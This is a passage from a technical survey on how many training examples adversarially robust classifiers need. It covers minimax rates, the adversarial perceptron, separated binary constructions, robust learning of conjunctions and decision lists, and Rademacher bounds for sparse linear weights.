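In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that nearest neighbours can also need exponentially fewer examples, for the same robustness, than a learner guaranteed to be correct only inside balls around its training examples. Successful adversarial training ensures only this kind of correctness. When the data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, an adversary can push a new example off the surface in many directions, and most of the resulting points lie outside every ball. The guarantee doesn't cover those points, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier extends each label halfway to the closest example of another class. A real network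 will often extend its labels sensibly too, so the result describes what the training guarantee implies and doesn't establish how adversarially trained networks behave.

### Optimal rates for smooth, overlapping classes

To find out whether robustness itself requires more data, one has to compare the best possible standard learner with the best possible robust learner. Statisticians do this with *minimax rates*, which describe how fast the best learner's error shrinks as the sample grows, on the hardest distribution in a family. Recent minimax rates cover learning that assumes no fixed form for the unknown function.

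For regression, where the learner estimates a function from noisy values, robustness increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. In *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, Peng and Yang (2024) measured error by the largest deviation over all inputs and perturbations. The optimal error with an adversary is the optimal error without one plus a term for how much the true function can vary within a perturbation set. The second term would remain even if the learner knew the function exactly.

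Their robust estimator starts from any good standard estimator. At each input, it averages the highest and lowest estimates within the adversary's reach. Its error is at most the standard estimator's error plus the unavoidable term, so any training set large enough for standard regression is also large enough for robust regression. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, extended the rates to average errors and gave an estimator that achieves them up to a logarithmic factor without knowing how smooth the function is.

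Classification is harder to analyse, because a tiny error in an estimated probability can create a new piece of decision boundary, and every input near that piece becomes vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues found the minimax rate for Euclidean attacks in November 2026. They describe the data by two numbers. The smoothness β is large if the probability of a positive label varies smoothly with the input, and the margin exponent α is large if this probability is seldom close to 1/2. If the smoothness is the same in all directions, the optimal robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error by an amount of order

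n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(ε).

The first term is the rate for standard classification. The second depends on the radius but not on n. It is of order ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ < 1 and of order ε when αβ > 1, with a logarithmic factor in some borderline cases. More data cannot remove it, because on the hardest distributions even a learner who knew the distribution would incur it.

With α = β = 1 and d = 10, for example, the rate is n^(−1/6) + ε. Because of the high dimension, reducing the first term to 0.01 takes on the order of 10¹² examples, with or without an adversary.

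However, a single classifier can't always achieve both the optimal standard rate and the optimal robust rate. Robustness requires more smoothing, which removes small pieces of decision boundary but lowers standard accuracy somewhat. In one case with d = 1 and a radius of n^(−1/2), Zhang and colleagues showed that the best robust rate is n^(−3/8), but a classifier that also keeps the optimal standard rate can achieve a robust rate no better than n^(−1/3). The two robust rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples.

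These results support the view that robustness need not increase the number of examples, but they don't test the factor (1/(1 − ε/r))^k. Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs occur throughout the cube with a density bounded above zero, which rules out empty space between classes. As with the worst-case bounds based on VC dimension, robust learning could still need more examples than standard learning on a particular distribution. Because Zhang and colleagues measure robust error against the lowest standard error, the radius term dominates when ε is large, and the rate then doesn't show how many examples are needed to approach the best robust error. A 2024 analysis by Liu and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is closer to the separated case because it requires the label probability to stay a fixed distance from 1/2 everywhere, but it provides only upper bounds.

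## Linear classes with margin to spare

Nearest-neighbour classifiers can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension d, even when the classes are well separated. Linear classifiers are less flexible, so separation can help them more. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) found that a robust linear classifier can need about d times as many examples as an accurate one when the perturbations are as large as the separation allows. If the perturbations are sufficiently smaller, the factor need not grow with d.

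### Margins before and after perturbation

A distribution is *linearly r-separable* if some linear classifier has zero robust error at perturbation radius r. Throughout this section, the adversary's radius ε equals r.

The *margin* γ is the largest distance a linear boundary can keep from all the data while classifying them correctly. The *aspect ratio* ρ is the diameter of the data (the greatest distance between any two points) divided by γ. The robust versions replace every data point with its full perturbation set. The *robust margin* γ_r is the margin of this enlarged data, and the *robust aspect ratio* ρ_r is its diameter divided by γ_r. All these distances are Euclidean, even against a sup-norm adversary, because the adversary's norm affects only the shape of the perturbation sets.

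The maximum-margin classifier is the linear classifier whose boundary is farthest from the training examples. By a classical result, its expected standard error is at most of order ρ²/n. This bound does not depend on the dimension d, so if ρ is constant, standard learning needs only on the order of 1/η examples to reach error η.

### Data with no margin to spare

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a lower bound for distributions that are linearly separable at radius r but at no larger radius, so the robust margin is zero. For every learner, they constructed such a distribution with an aspect ratio of at most about 31, on which the learner's expected robust error is at least of order d/n. The maximum-margin classifier's standard error on the same distribution is of order 1/n.

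An example with two vertical line segments of length 1, side by side, shows why. On each segment, the lower part is negative, the upper part is positive, and a gap of length 4/9 separates them. The gaps may be at slightly different heights. Any line that passes through both gaps is perfectly accurate, but a robust line must also stay at least r away from the four endpoints of the gaps. The gaps are just wide enough for one such line, which passes through both midpoints.

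If the learner's line crosses one segment 0.01 above the gap's midpoint, it still makes no standard errors. But the adversary can push the positive examples within 0.01 of the gap across the line, and these make up 1.8% of all examples on the segment. To avoid such errors, the learner must locate the midpoint precisely, and only examples near the ends of the gap help with that.

In d dimensions there are d parallel segments, each with its own gap. A training set of n examples puts about n/d on each segment. The example closest to the gap is typically at a distance of order d/n from it, so each midpoint is uncertain by about that much. The robust error is roughly the average of the d offsets, so it is also of order d/n. Offsets of up to 2/9 do not reduce standard accuracy.

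In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) proved that the maximum-margin classifiers for all norms are the same at the largest radius at which a linear classifier can still separate the perturbed training examples.

Linear classifiers have VC dimension d + 1, so the voting methods of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri achieve a rate of order d/n or better on every linearly r-separable distribution.

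The proof covers only learners that output a linear classifier, although for sup-norm perturbations the argument extends to all learners. In that case the adversary can move an example from the end of a gap exactly to the midpoint, so any robust classifier has to switch labels there.

The second limitation is that the bound applies only to very small errors. The proof places every gap's midpoint within a distance Δ of the middle of its segment and requires Δ to be below about 1/d³. A learner can then achieve a robust error of at most 3Δ without any training data by choosing the boundary through the middles of all segments. For d = 100, that is about 3 in a million. Against a sup-norm adversary, the same construction works with Δ of order 1/√d, so the factor of d appears at target errors below that order. The construction does not establish this factor at a fixed target error, such as 1%,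 as d grows.

### The adversarial perceptron

If the robust margin is positive, a simple algorithm can need far fewer than d/η examples. The perceptron is a classical method that goes through the training set once and corrects its weights after each mistake. The version of Bhattacharjee and colleagues attacks each example first:

```
w ← 0
choose k at random from 0, 1, ..., n
for i = 1, ..., k:
    x′ ← the point within distance r of x_i that minimizes y_i (w·x′)
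    if y_i (w·x′) ≤ 0:
        w ← w + y_i x′
return the classifier sign(w·x)
```

The attack is easy to compute for a linear classifier. The random stopping point k is there for the proof, and a simpler version uses all n examples.

Suppose first that the boundary with the largest robust margin, γ_r, passes through the origin. If the longest perturbed input has length R, the algorithm makes at most R²/γ_r² updates, however many examples it sees.

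1. Every perturbed input x′ with label y satisfies y(u·x′) ≥ γ_r, by the definition of the robust margin. Each update therefore raises u·w by at least γ_r. After t updates, u·w ≥ tγ_r.
2. An update happens only when y(w·x′) ≤ 0. The squared length of the new weights is ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x′) + ‖x′‖², which is at most ‖w‖² + R². After t updates, ‖w‖ ≤ R√t.
3. Since u has length 1, u·w can't exceed ‖w‖. So tγ_r ≤ R√t, which gives t ≤ R²/γ_r².

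To turn this into a bound on the expected robust error, imagine running the algorithm through n + 1 random examples without stopping. The algorithm updates on an example exactly when its current classifier makes a robust error there. The current classifier has not yet seen that example, so the probability of an update equals its expected robust error. Over the whole run, these n + 1 expected errors add up to at most R²/γ_r². Stopping at a random k picks one of the n + 1 classifiers with equal probability, so

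expected robust error ≤ R² / (γ_r²(n + 1)).

If the boundary does not pass through the origin, the algorithm shifts the data so that one example lies at the origin and adds a constant coordinate to every input. This changes the bound by only a constant factor, so the bound is of order ρ_r²/n.

The same proof works for kernel classifiers, which map inputs into another space, possibly of infinite dimension, and draw a linear boundary there. We must then measure R and the robust margin in the new space, after mapping the full perturbation sets. With a Gaussian kernel, every mapped input has length 1, so the bound depends only on the robust margin and n. But finding the worst perturbation becomes a harder optimization problem, and the proof assumes an exact solution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not extend their lower bound to kernels.

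The mistake bound also limits the computation needed to fit a training set, because the algorithm makes at most R²/γ_r² updates even if it goes through the same examples repeatedly. Other update rules can be much slower. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) shows that if each round of adversarial training picks an arbitrary linear classifier that separates all the perturbed examples found so far, it can need a number of rounds exponential in d to reach a useful margin, even with only two training points. With gradient updates, the number of rounds is polynomial in the inverse of the margin left after perturbation.

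For classes other than linear ones, the counterpart of spare margin is *tolerance*. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) compares a learner attacked at radius r with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius. Its bound on the number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension but exponential in the dimension of the space. Montasser later removed both the exponential factor and the need for a larger radius. For linear classes, by contrast, spare margin can reduce the number of examples below what the VC dimension gives.

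### Does the bound depend on dimension?

The bound ρ_r²/n does not contain d, but ρ_r can grow with d, depending on the adversary's norm and the data.

In any dimension, a Euclidean adversary of radius r reduces the margin from γ to γ − r and adds 2r to the diameter. With a diameter of 10 and a margin of 1, an adversary of radius 0.5 raises the aspect ratio from 10 to 22, which multiplies the bound by 4.8. A radius of 0.9 multiplies it by 139. Most of the increase comes from the term (1/(1 − r/γ))². For nearest neighbours, the exponent in the corresponding factor was the intrinsic dimension k instead of 2.

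A sup-norm adversary can add up to 2r√d to the Euclidean diameter, since a sup-norm ball of radius r has corners at distance r√d from its centre. It also reduces the distance to a boundary with unit weights w by r‖w‖₁, which can be anywhere from r to r√d. The bound stays constant only if the robust margin also grows like √d. Two distributions with r = 0.5 illustrate this:

- Spread signal: each coordinate is yθ_i times either 0.8 or 1.2, at random, where every θ_i is +1 or −1 and unknown to the learner.
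- Concentrated signal: the first coordinate equals y, and each of the others is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, independently of the label.

In the spread case, the robust margin is 0.3√d and the longest perturbed input has length 1.7√d, so their ratio does not depend on d. In the concentrated case, the robust margin is 0.5 for every d, but the length of the longest perturbed input grows roughly as 0.5√d.

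| Signal | d | R²/γ² (no adversary) | R²/γ_r² | Examples that guarantee 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100 | 2.25 | 32 | about 3,200 |
| Spread | 10,000 | 2.25 | 32 | about 3,200 |
| Concentrated | 100 | 2.0 | 152 | about 15,200 |
| Concentrated | 10,000 | 2.0 | 10,412 | about 1.04 million |

The algorithm can do much better than these upper bounds. In the spread case, it reaches zero robust error with a single example, because every weight gets the right sign and no perturbation can change the sign of any coordinate.

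In the concentrated case with d = 10,000, training on one example gives zero standard error but 100% robust error. The adversarial perceptron then updates on nearly every example until it has seen about 5,000. Each update raises the first weight by 0.5, while the other 9,999 weights fluctuate between about −0.5 and 0.5, with an average absolute value of 0.25. The classifier becomes robust only when the first weight exceeds the sum of the others' absolute values, about 2,500.

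This dependence on d comes from the algorithm. A learner that limits the ℓ1 norm of its weights would put all its weight on the first coordinate after one example and have robust error zero. The dimension-free bound therefore holds for Euclidean perturbations of data with a fixed diameter and margin. For sup-norm perturbations it holds only on some distributions, and on others the guarantee is no better than the order d/n bound from the VC dimension.

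### Too few examples

When n is well below ρ_r², the upper bound guarantees nothing, and adversarially perturbing the training examples can increase robust error. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved that this increase can occur in a model where the first coordinate determines the label and the other d − 1 are Gaussian noise. The adversary can shift only the first coordinate. They compared the maximum-margin classifiers for the original and perturbed training examples and showed that, if n is below d − 1, robust error increases steadily with the radius used in training.

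Suppose the first coordinate is 6 or −6, the noise has standard deviation 1, d = 10,000 and r = 4.5. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has zero robust error and a robust margin of 1.5. With 50 training examples, the formula of Clarysse and colleagues gives a robust error of about 26% after ordinary training and 44% after adversarial training. The attack moves the training examples to within 1.5 of the true boundary, so the first coordinate contributes less to separating them. The learner then relies more on the noise coordinates, which easily separate 50 examples by chance. A typical input has length 100, so the squared ratio of length to robust margin is about 4,400, far above the number of training examples.

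Clarysse and colleagues saw the same pattern on subsets of CIFAR-10 when the adversary covered a 2-by-2-pixel patch. Adversarial training increased robust error when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many.

### Comparison with the Gaussian gaps

On linearly r-separable data, a single classifier achieves zero standard error and zero robust error. But Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) showed in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that no classifier minimizes both errors for overlapping Gaussian classes that are not equally common. Even when the Gaussian classes are equally common, the best robust error is higher than the best standard error.

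Dan and colleagues measured how far a learner's error exceeds the best possible error. For both standard and robust learning, this excess shrinks like d/n, multiplied by a factor roughly proportional to the best possible error. The standard and robust excesses therefore differ by a factor of about the ratio of the two best possible errors.

For example, suppose both classes have noise of standard deviation 1 and centres at distance r = 4 from the origin, with a Euclidean adversary of radius 2. The best standard error is 0.003% and the best robust error is 2.3%, about 700 times as high. For the same n, the excess robust error is several hundred times the excess standard error. But relative to the best possible error in each case, robust learning is no slower. The ratio of the two excess errors stays bounded when the adversary's radius is at most of order 1/r. For much larger radii and distances,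 it can be exponential in d.

Even when the Gaussians are far apart, this result differs from the one for separated data. The best possible errors, standard and robust, both approach zero, but their ratio goes to infinity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also considered training sets just small enough to look linearly r-separable, where n is on the order of 1/(best robust error). The lower bound of Dan and colleagues then gives a robust error of only about d/n², much less than the d/n for separated data.

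The √d gap of Schmidt and colleagues is closer to the separated case than this comparison suggests, because it is for a fixed target error of 1%. In the earlier example (d = 10,000, σ = 5, radius 0.5), the best standard and robust errors are both below 10⁻²², yet the averaged classifier needed ten examples for robustness and one for accuracy.

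## Binary, separated data that still need exponentially many examples

In the Bernoulli model, binary features reduced the number of examples needed for robust learning to one. Prach and Lampert constructed data whose large features are also binary and whose classes are far apart. An accurate classifier for this data needs no examples, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples exponential in the dimension d.

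### A tiny coordinate that reveals the label

The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are independent random bits, equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. A function φ, unknown to the learner, assigns +1 or −1 to each of the 2^(d−1) possible strings of bits. The last coordinate is δ·φ(x₁, …, x_(d−1)), where δ is a small positive number, and the label is the sign of that coordinate. The function φ can be any function of the bits, however irregular. Prach and Lampert proved three properties:

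- A perfectly robust classifier exists. It ignores the last coordinate, replaces each of the others with its sign and applies φ. No perturbation smaller than 1, in the sup-norm or the Euclidean norm, can change any of these signs.
- An accurate linear classifier needs no training. It outputs the sign of the last coordinate, which is the correct label for every φ.
- For any number of examples n, if d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% at radius δ, on average over all functions φ.

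Two inputs with different labels must differ in at least one bit, so they are at least 2 apart and the data are r-separated with r = 1. The adversary's radius δ can be a hundredth or a millionth of r. The factor of d that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for linear classifiers appeared only when the radius was as large as the data allowed.

### The proof with a million examples

For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is about 19.9, so d = 27. There are 26 random bits and 2^26 = 67,108,864 possible strings.

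1. The adversary sets the last coordinate to 0, which takes a perturbation of exactly δ. The classifier then has only the 26 bits to go on.
2. Each training example reveals the value of φ at one string. A million examples reveal it at no more than a million strings, or 1.49% of them.
3. A new input has one of these strings with probability at most 1.49%. Suppose that the learner is always right in this case.
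4. Otherwise, the training set contains no information about the label. Averaging over all φ amounts to choosing each of its values by a fair coin flip, and the values at other strings say nothing about this one. Any prediction is wrong half the time.
5. The average robust error is therefore at least (1 − 0.0149)/2 = 49.25%, so robust accuracy is at most 50.75%.

In general, the average robust error is at least 1/2 − n/2^d. The choice of d makes n/2^d at most 1/128, which gives the 51% in the theorem.

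On average, a learner can do no better than memorize the labels it sees and guess the rest, as in the earlier example of separated points with coin-flip labels. Reaching a robust error of 1% therefore takes about 3.9 × 2^(d−1) examples, or 263 million when d = 27, and each additional bit doubles the number. Prach and Lampert's bound for nearest neighbours shows that exponentially many examples are also enough for any separated data in a bounded region.

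When the perturbation radius is below δ, the sign of the last coordinate is a robust classifier, so robust learning needs no examples. From δ up to 1, it needs hundreds of millions.

A learner can still succeed on some φ without contradicting the theorem. For example, a learner that always guesses the same function succeeds when that function is the true one. But there are 2^67,108,864 possible functions, and no learner does well on more than a tiny share of them.

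### Why binary features and separation are not enough

Thresholding works as well here as in the Bernoulli model, since it restores all 26 bits exactly. The learner must then predict the label from the bits, an ordinary learning problem that takes hundreds of millions of examples. A standard learner can avoid this problem by using the last coordinate, but a robust learner can't rely on that coordinate.

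Removing the last coordinate closes the gap, because both tasks then need 263 million examples. Enlarging it to ±1 also closes the gap, because thresholding then protects it and neither task needs any examples. An exponential gap requires both a hard-to-learn rule on the large features and a shortcut small enough for the adversary to erase.

The linear shortcut does not help a robust learner either. Once the adversary erases the last coordinate, a linear classifier can classify every string correctly only if φ is itself a linear threshold function of the bits, and at most 2^676 of the 2^67,108,864 possible functions are.

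Hanneke and Shaeiri's worst-case bounds allow an exponential gap only if every class containing the required robust classifiers has an exponential VC dimension. Here every such class has a VC dimension of at least 2^(d−1), because the robust classifiers can label the 2^(d−1) strings in every possible way.

Greater separation would not help either. Lange and colleagues point out that learning robust functions can take exponentially many samples when the inputs come from a large error-correcting code, a set of strings that are far apart. Each string can have any label while the classifier stays constant around it. Standard learning is equally hard in their example, but adding a tiny coordinate that reveals the label would make standard learning trivial and create the same gap between standard and robust learning.

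### Counting the possible rules

Robust learning needs fewer examples when the rule φ is simpler, as the finite-list argument of Bubeck and colleagues shows. If φ belongs to a known list of M functions, the learner can threshold the bits, ignore the last coordinate and pick any function on the list that fits the training set. With (ln M + ln 100)/η examples, the learner's robust error is at most η with probability at least 99%. The table applies this formula to 26 bits, with η = 1%.

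| Rule | Possible rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one unknown bit | 26 | about 800 |
| Require every bit in an unknown set to be +1 | 2^26 | about 2,300 |
| Weighted vote of the bits | at most 2^676 | about 47,000 |
| Any function | 2^67,108,864 | about 4.7 billion |

For arbitrary functions, the formula overestimates the number of examples needed, since memorizing reaches an average error of 1% with 263 million. In the other rows, a modest training set is enough, even though the large features and the distances between classes are exactly the same, because each example reveals more about inputs the learner has not seen. An example of a vote, for instance, restricts the weights and so the labels of many strings, whereas an example of an arbitrary function reveals the label of only one.

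In the Bernoulli model, the rule is a vote in which every weight is +1 or −1. One example is enough to learn it, fewer than the number of possible rules suggests, because the inputs cluster around two opposite corners and a rough estimate of the weights classifies most of them correctly. If a last coordinate equal to δ times the label were added, standard learning would need no examples and robust learning would still need only one. The added coordinate therefore creates only a small gap between the two when the underlying rule is easy to learn.

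Bubeck and colleagues used the same kind of shortcut in 2018 to show that robust learning can be computationally hard. In their data, one coordinate is 0 in one class and a small constant in the other. The remaining coordinates look almost Gaussian in both classes, and their distributions differ between the classes only within an unknown low-dimensional subspace. The logarithm of the number of candidate subspaces is at most of order d, so order d examples are enough for robust learning. But finding the subspace is computationally hard, at least for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages.

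In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues adapted the device to an adversary who flips whole bits, which thresholding doesn't protect against. They repeat each bit 2k + 1 times and append the label as a single extra bit. A majority vote over the copies undoes any k flips, but the adversary can flip the label bit. The number of examples sufficient for robust learning again grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules and doesn't depend on k.

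### Conjunctions and decision lists

The same paper studies how many flips a learner can withstand when the rule is very simple and there is no shortcut. A *monotone conjunction* on n bits, now written as 0 and 1, outputs 1 exactly when every bit in some unknown set is 1. Standard learning takes on the order of n examples. The learner starts with all n bits in the set and deletes any bit that is 0 in a positive example.

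The inputs follow a *log-Lipschitz* distribution, which means that flipping one bit of a string changes its probability by at most a constant factor α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. Every string can occur, so some positive inputs are one flip away from negative ones and the classes are not separated.

Gourdeau and colleagues therefore define robust error differently. They compare the classifier's answer on a perturbed input with the true rule's label for that input, not with the original label. A flip that turns a positive string into a negative one therefore changes the correct answer too. The true rule always has robust error zero under this definition, whereas its robust error in the usual sense can be 1, for example if the label is the parity of some set of bits and the adversary can flip one of them.

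With their definition, conjunctions are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples if the number of flips ρ is at most of order log n. If ρ grows faster than log n, polynomially many examples are not enough, even under the uniform distribution. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for any constant κ below 2 and large enough n, a robust learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples.

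The case ρ = 10 shows why. Take two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common, and uniform inputs. A random input satisfies a given conjunction with probability about one in a million. With 363,000 examples, there is an even chance that every label is 0 under both conjunctions, so the learner can't tell which one is true. Yet at least half of all inputs already have 10 or more of a given conjunction's 20 bits set to 1, so ten flips are enough to satisfy it. For about half of all inputs, the adversary can therefore reach a string on which the two conjunctions disagree, and any classifier is wrong there under one of them. If the two conjunctions are equally likely to be the true one, the average robust error is at least about 1/8. Each additional flip allowed to the adversary roughly quadruples the number of examples at which this argument applies.

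When ρ is of order log n, the learner can handle short and long conjunctions differently. Positive examples of a short conjunction are common enough to identify it exactly. For a sufficiently long one, the adversary can rarely set all the missing bits, so always answering 0 is nearly correct. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that a learner can thus be robust without identifying the rule exactly. For parities under the uniform distribution, by contrast, slightly more than n examples usually give enough linear equations to determine the unknown set, and the learner then withstands any number of flips in this sense.

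The 2022 paper extends the positive result to *decision lists*, which check a series of conditions in order and output the value attached to the first one that holds. In a k-decision list, each condition involves at most k bits. For every fixed k, polynomially many examples are enough to learn k-decision lists robustly against log n bit flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm until its standard error is much smaller than the target robust error. The proof shows that if two k-decision lists disagree on a rare enough set of strings, few inputs lie within log n flips of that set.

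However, the resulting polynomial has a very high degree in the inverse of the target error. The degree is of order 8^k(1 + α)^(2k²), an expression that for uniform inputs is already 32 at k = 1 and 16,384 at k = 2. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether these bounds can be much improved, and whether every sample-efficient standard learner is robust to log n flips under the uniform distribution, as is true for all the classes studied so far.

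These lower bounds depend on the definition of robust error. In the example with ρ = 10, a classifier that always answers 0 has a robust error of about one in a million under the usual definition, where a perturbed input keeps its original label. Under Gourdeau and colleagues' definition, the error is about 59%. The exponential growth in ρ comes from requiring correct answers on strings that almost never occur in the data. In Prach and Lampert's construction, every string is equally common and the usual definition applies, so the difficulty comes from the rule itself.

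The choice of definition also reverses the result for arbitrary distributions. Suppose the rule copies one of two bits that are always equal in the data. No amount of data reveals which bit it copies, but an adversary can make the two differ with one flip. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that against even one flip, the only classes learnable from polynomially many examples on every distribution are trivial ones, which contain either a single function or two that disagree everywhere. Under the usual definition, a finite VC dimension is enough.

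### The objection that φ is unnatural

Real labelling tasks are unlikely to resemble a random function of the bits. Prach and Lampert's proof follows the pattern of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no learner beats guessing on average over all possible labellings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that these theorems have little relevance in practice because they assume labels without structure. Nearly all labellings are incompressible, meaning they have no description much shorter than the full list of labels. Real learning problems share a lot of structure, which a learner that prefers simple labellings can exploit.

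This objection is right about images, but the construction was not meant as a model of them. Networks learn to classify images accurately from existing datasets, and human vision shows that robust classifiers exist. Prach and Lampert use the construction to show that these two conditions do not guarantee that a network can learn to be robust from the same data. Any theorem guaranteeing that robust learning needs few extra samples must therefore assume something about the labelling rule, in addition to binary features or separated classes.

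The rule also doesn't have to be arbitrary in all its bits to cause trouble. Suppose the label is an arbitrary function of only j of the large features, and the learner even knows which j. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the highest possible robust accuracy on average is:

| Features that matter (j) | Possible patterns | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | above 99.99% |
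| 14 | 16,384 | 97.6% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 76.7% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 58.7% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 52.3% |

A rule with a short description can be just as hard to learn in practice. Degwekar and colleagues strengthened the earlier example with pseudorandom strings by adding error-correcting codes. A short secret key determines the rule, so a small number of examples contains enough information to find it. There is an efficient classifier that withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but if the cryptography is sound, no efficient learner can find a robust classifier that does noticeably better than guessing. Degwekar and colleagues also proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their strong sense, could serve as a basis for cryptography. They doubt that natural image tasks are hard in this way, because they would be very surprised if classifying images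 could serve that purpose.

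## Sparse weights under sup-norm perturbations

One common assumption is that the label depends on a weighted sum of the coordinates and that the weights are *sparse*, meaning most of them are zero. Sparse weights help against a sup-norm adversary because a learner needs fewer examples to find them and because the adversary gains nothing by changing coordinates whose weight is zero.

### How much the adversary removes

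As in the Gaussian model, a sup-norm adversary does the most harm to a linear classifier by shifting every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. Each shift costs the correct label ε|w_i|, so

lowest value of y(w·x′) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁.

With more than two classes, the adversary can reduce the lead of class a over class b by ε‖w_a − w_b‖₁, where w_a and w_b are the weights of the two classes.

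With two classes and a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, the adversary lowers the score by between ε and ε√d, depending on the weights. If only s weights are non-zero, the reduction is at most ε√s.

### Fitting random labels under attack

The identity applies to one given classifier, but a learner chooses among many, and some may do well on the training set by chance. Rademacher complexity measures how easily this can happen. A separate fair coin flip gives each of the n training inputs x_i a random sign σ_i. The Rademacher complexity is the mean, over all coin flips, of the largest average of σ_i f(x_i) that any function f in the class achieves.

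A class with only one function has complexity 0, because its average is as likely to be negative as positive. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs has complexity 1. A class containing just the constants +1 and −1 has complexity of about 0.08 for 100 examples, because the better constant always matches the majority of the flips.

For robust learning, we replace f(x_i) with the worst-case score y_i(w·x_i′). The identity then adds the term −ε‖w‖₁ times the average coin flip. When that average is negative, a function with a large ‖w‖₁ benefits; when it is positive, a small ‖w‖₁ is better. The average flip is typically about 1/√n in size and is negative half the time, so the added complexity is at most ε/(2√n) times the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class. This largest value depends on how the class limits its weights:

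| Limit on the weights | Standard complexity, at most | Added by the adversary, at most |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | W · max‖x‖₂ / √n | εW√d / (2√n) |
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | W · max‖x‖∞ · √(2 ln(2d)) / √n | εW / (2√n) |

Here max‖x‖₂ is the largest Euclidean length of a training input, and max‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate of a training input. With an ℓ1 limit, the added term does not grow with the dimension, but the standard term still contains a factor of √(log d), because a function in this class can put all its weight on the coordinate that happens to match the coin flips best, and this match improves as the number of coordinates grows.

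Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved bounds of this form for sup-norm attacks, together with lower bounds showing that the √d for Euclidean-limited weights is unavoidable in this measure. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended them to every ℓp perturbation norm. If the class limits the ℓr norm of the weights, the added term is at most

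εW · max(d^(1/p* − 1/r), 1) / (2√n), where 1/p + 1/p* = 1.

For sup-norm attacks, the dual exponent p* is 1, so only an ℓ1 limit on the weights (r = 1) avoids a factor that grows as a power of the dimension d. For Euclidean attacks, p* is 2, and either an ℓ1 or a Euclidean limit avoids that factor. The lower bound is within a factor of about 2.4 of the sum of the standard and added terms.

These complexities lead to a guarantee on robust error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a robust error of at most

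(share of training examples with worst-case score below ρ) + (2/ρ) · (adversarial complexity) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

for any score threshold ρ > 0 fixed in advance. Cullina and colleagues found that an adversary leaves the VC dimension of linear classifiers at d + 1. The two results are compatible, because VC dimension does not depend on the size of the weights or inputs.

### Four combinations of dense and sparse

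An ℓ1 limit looks better in the table only because W is the same in both rows. The limit has to be large enough to admit a good classifier, and a good classifier may have a much larger ℓ1 norm than Euclidean norm. Tsilivis and colleagues took this into account. They assumed that some weight vector w* classifies every perturbed input correctly, and we can scale w* so that its worst-case score is at least 1. The learner picks the classifier with the smallest norm that achieves such scores on the training set. Apart from the last term above, its robust error is then at most 2B/√n, where B depends on the norm:

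- ℓ1: B = max‖x‖∞ · ‖w*‖₁ · √(2 ln(2d)) + ε‖w*‖₁
- Euclidean: B = max‖x‖₂ · ‖w*‖₂ + ε‖w*‖₂√d

They compared the two bounds for vectors whose non-zero entries are all of order 1. A dense vector has about d such entries and a k-sparse one has about k. Up to constant factors, B is:

| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| k-sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
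| dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because rescaling w* changes both of its entries by the same factor.

The adversary has the largest effect when both the weights and the inputs are sparse. Suppose k = 10 and every non-zero entry is 1 or −1. The table gives B and the number of examples, n, at which 2B/√n falls to 10%.

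| d | ε | B, ℓ1 | B, Euclidean | Examples, ℓ1 | Examples, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 44.5 | 10.0 | 792,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 828,000 | 693,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 53.9 | 10.0 | 1.16 million | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 54.9 | 326.2 | 1.20 million | 42.6 million |

Without an adversary, the Euclidean bound is lower than the ℓ1 bound at both d = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000. At ε = 0.1, the two bounds are close at d = 10,000 and cross near d = 13,000, and at d = 1,000,000 the Euclidean bound is six times the ℓ1 bound. The adversary multiplies the number of examples in the Euclidean guarantee by 17 at d = 10,000 and by about 1,060 at d = 1,000,000. It increases the number in the ℓ1 guarantee by less than 5% in both dimensions.

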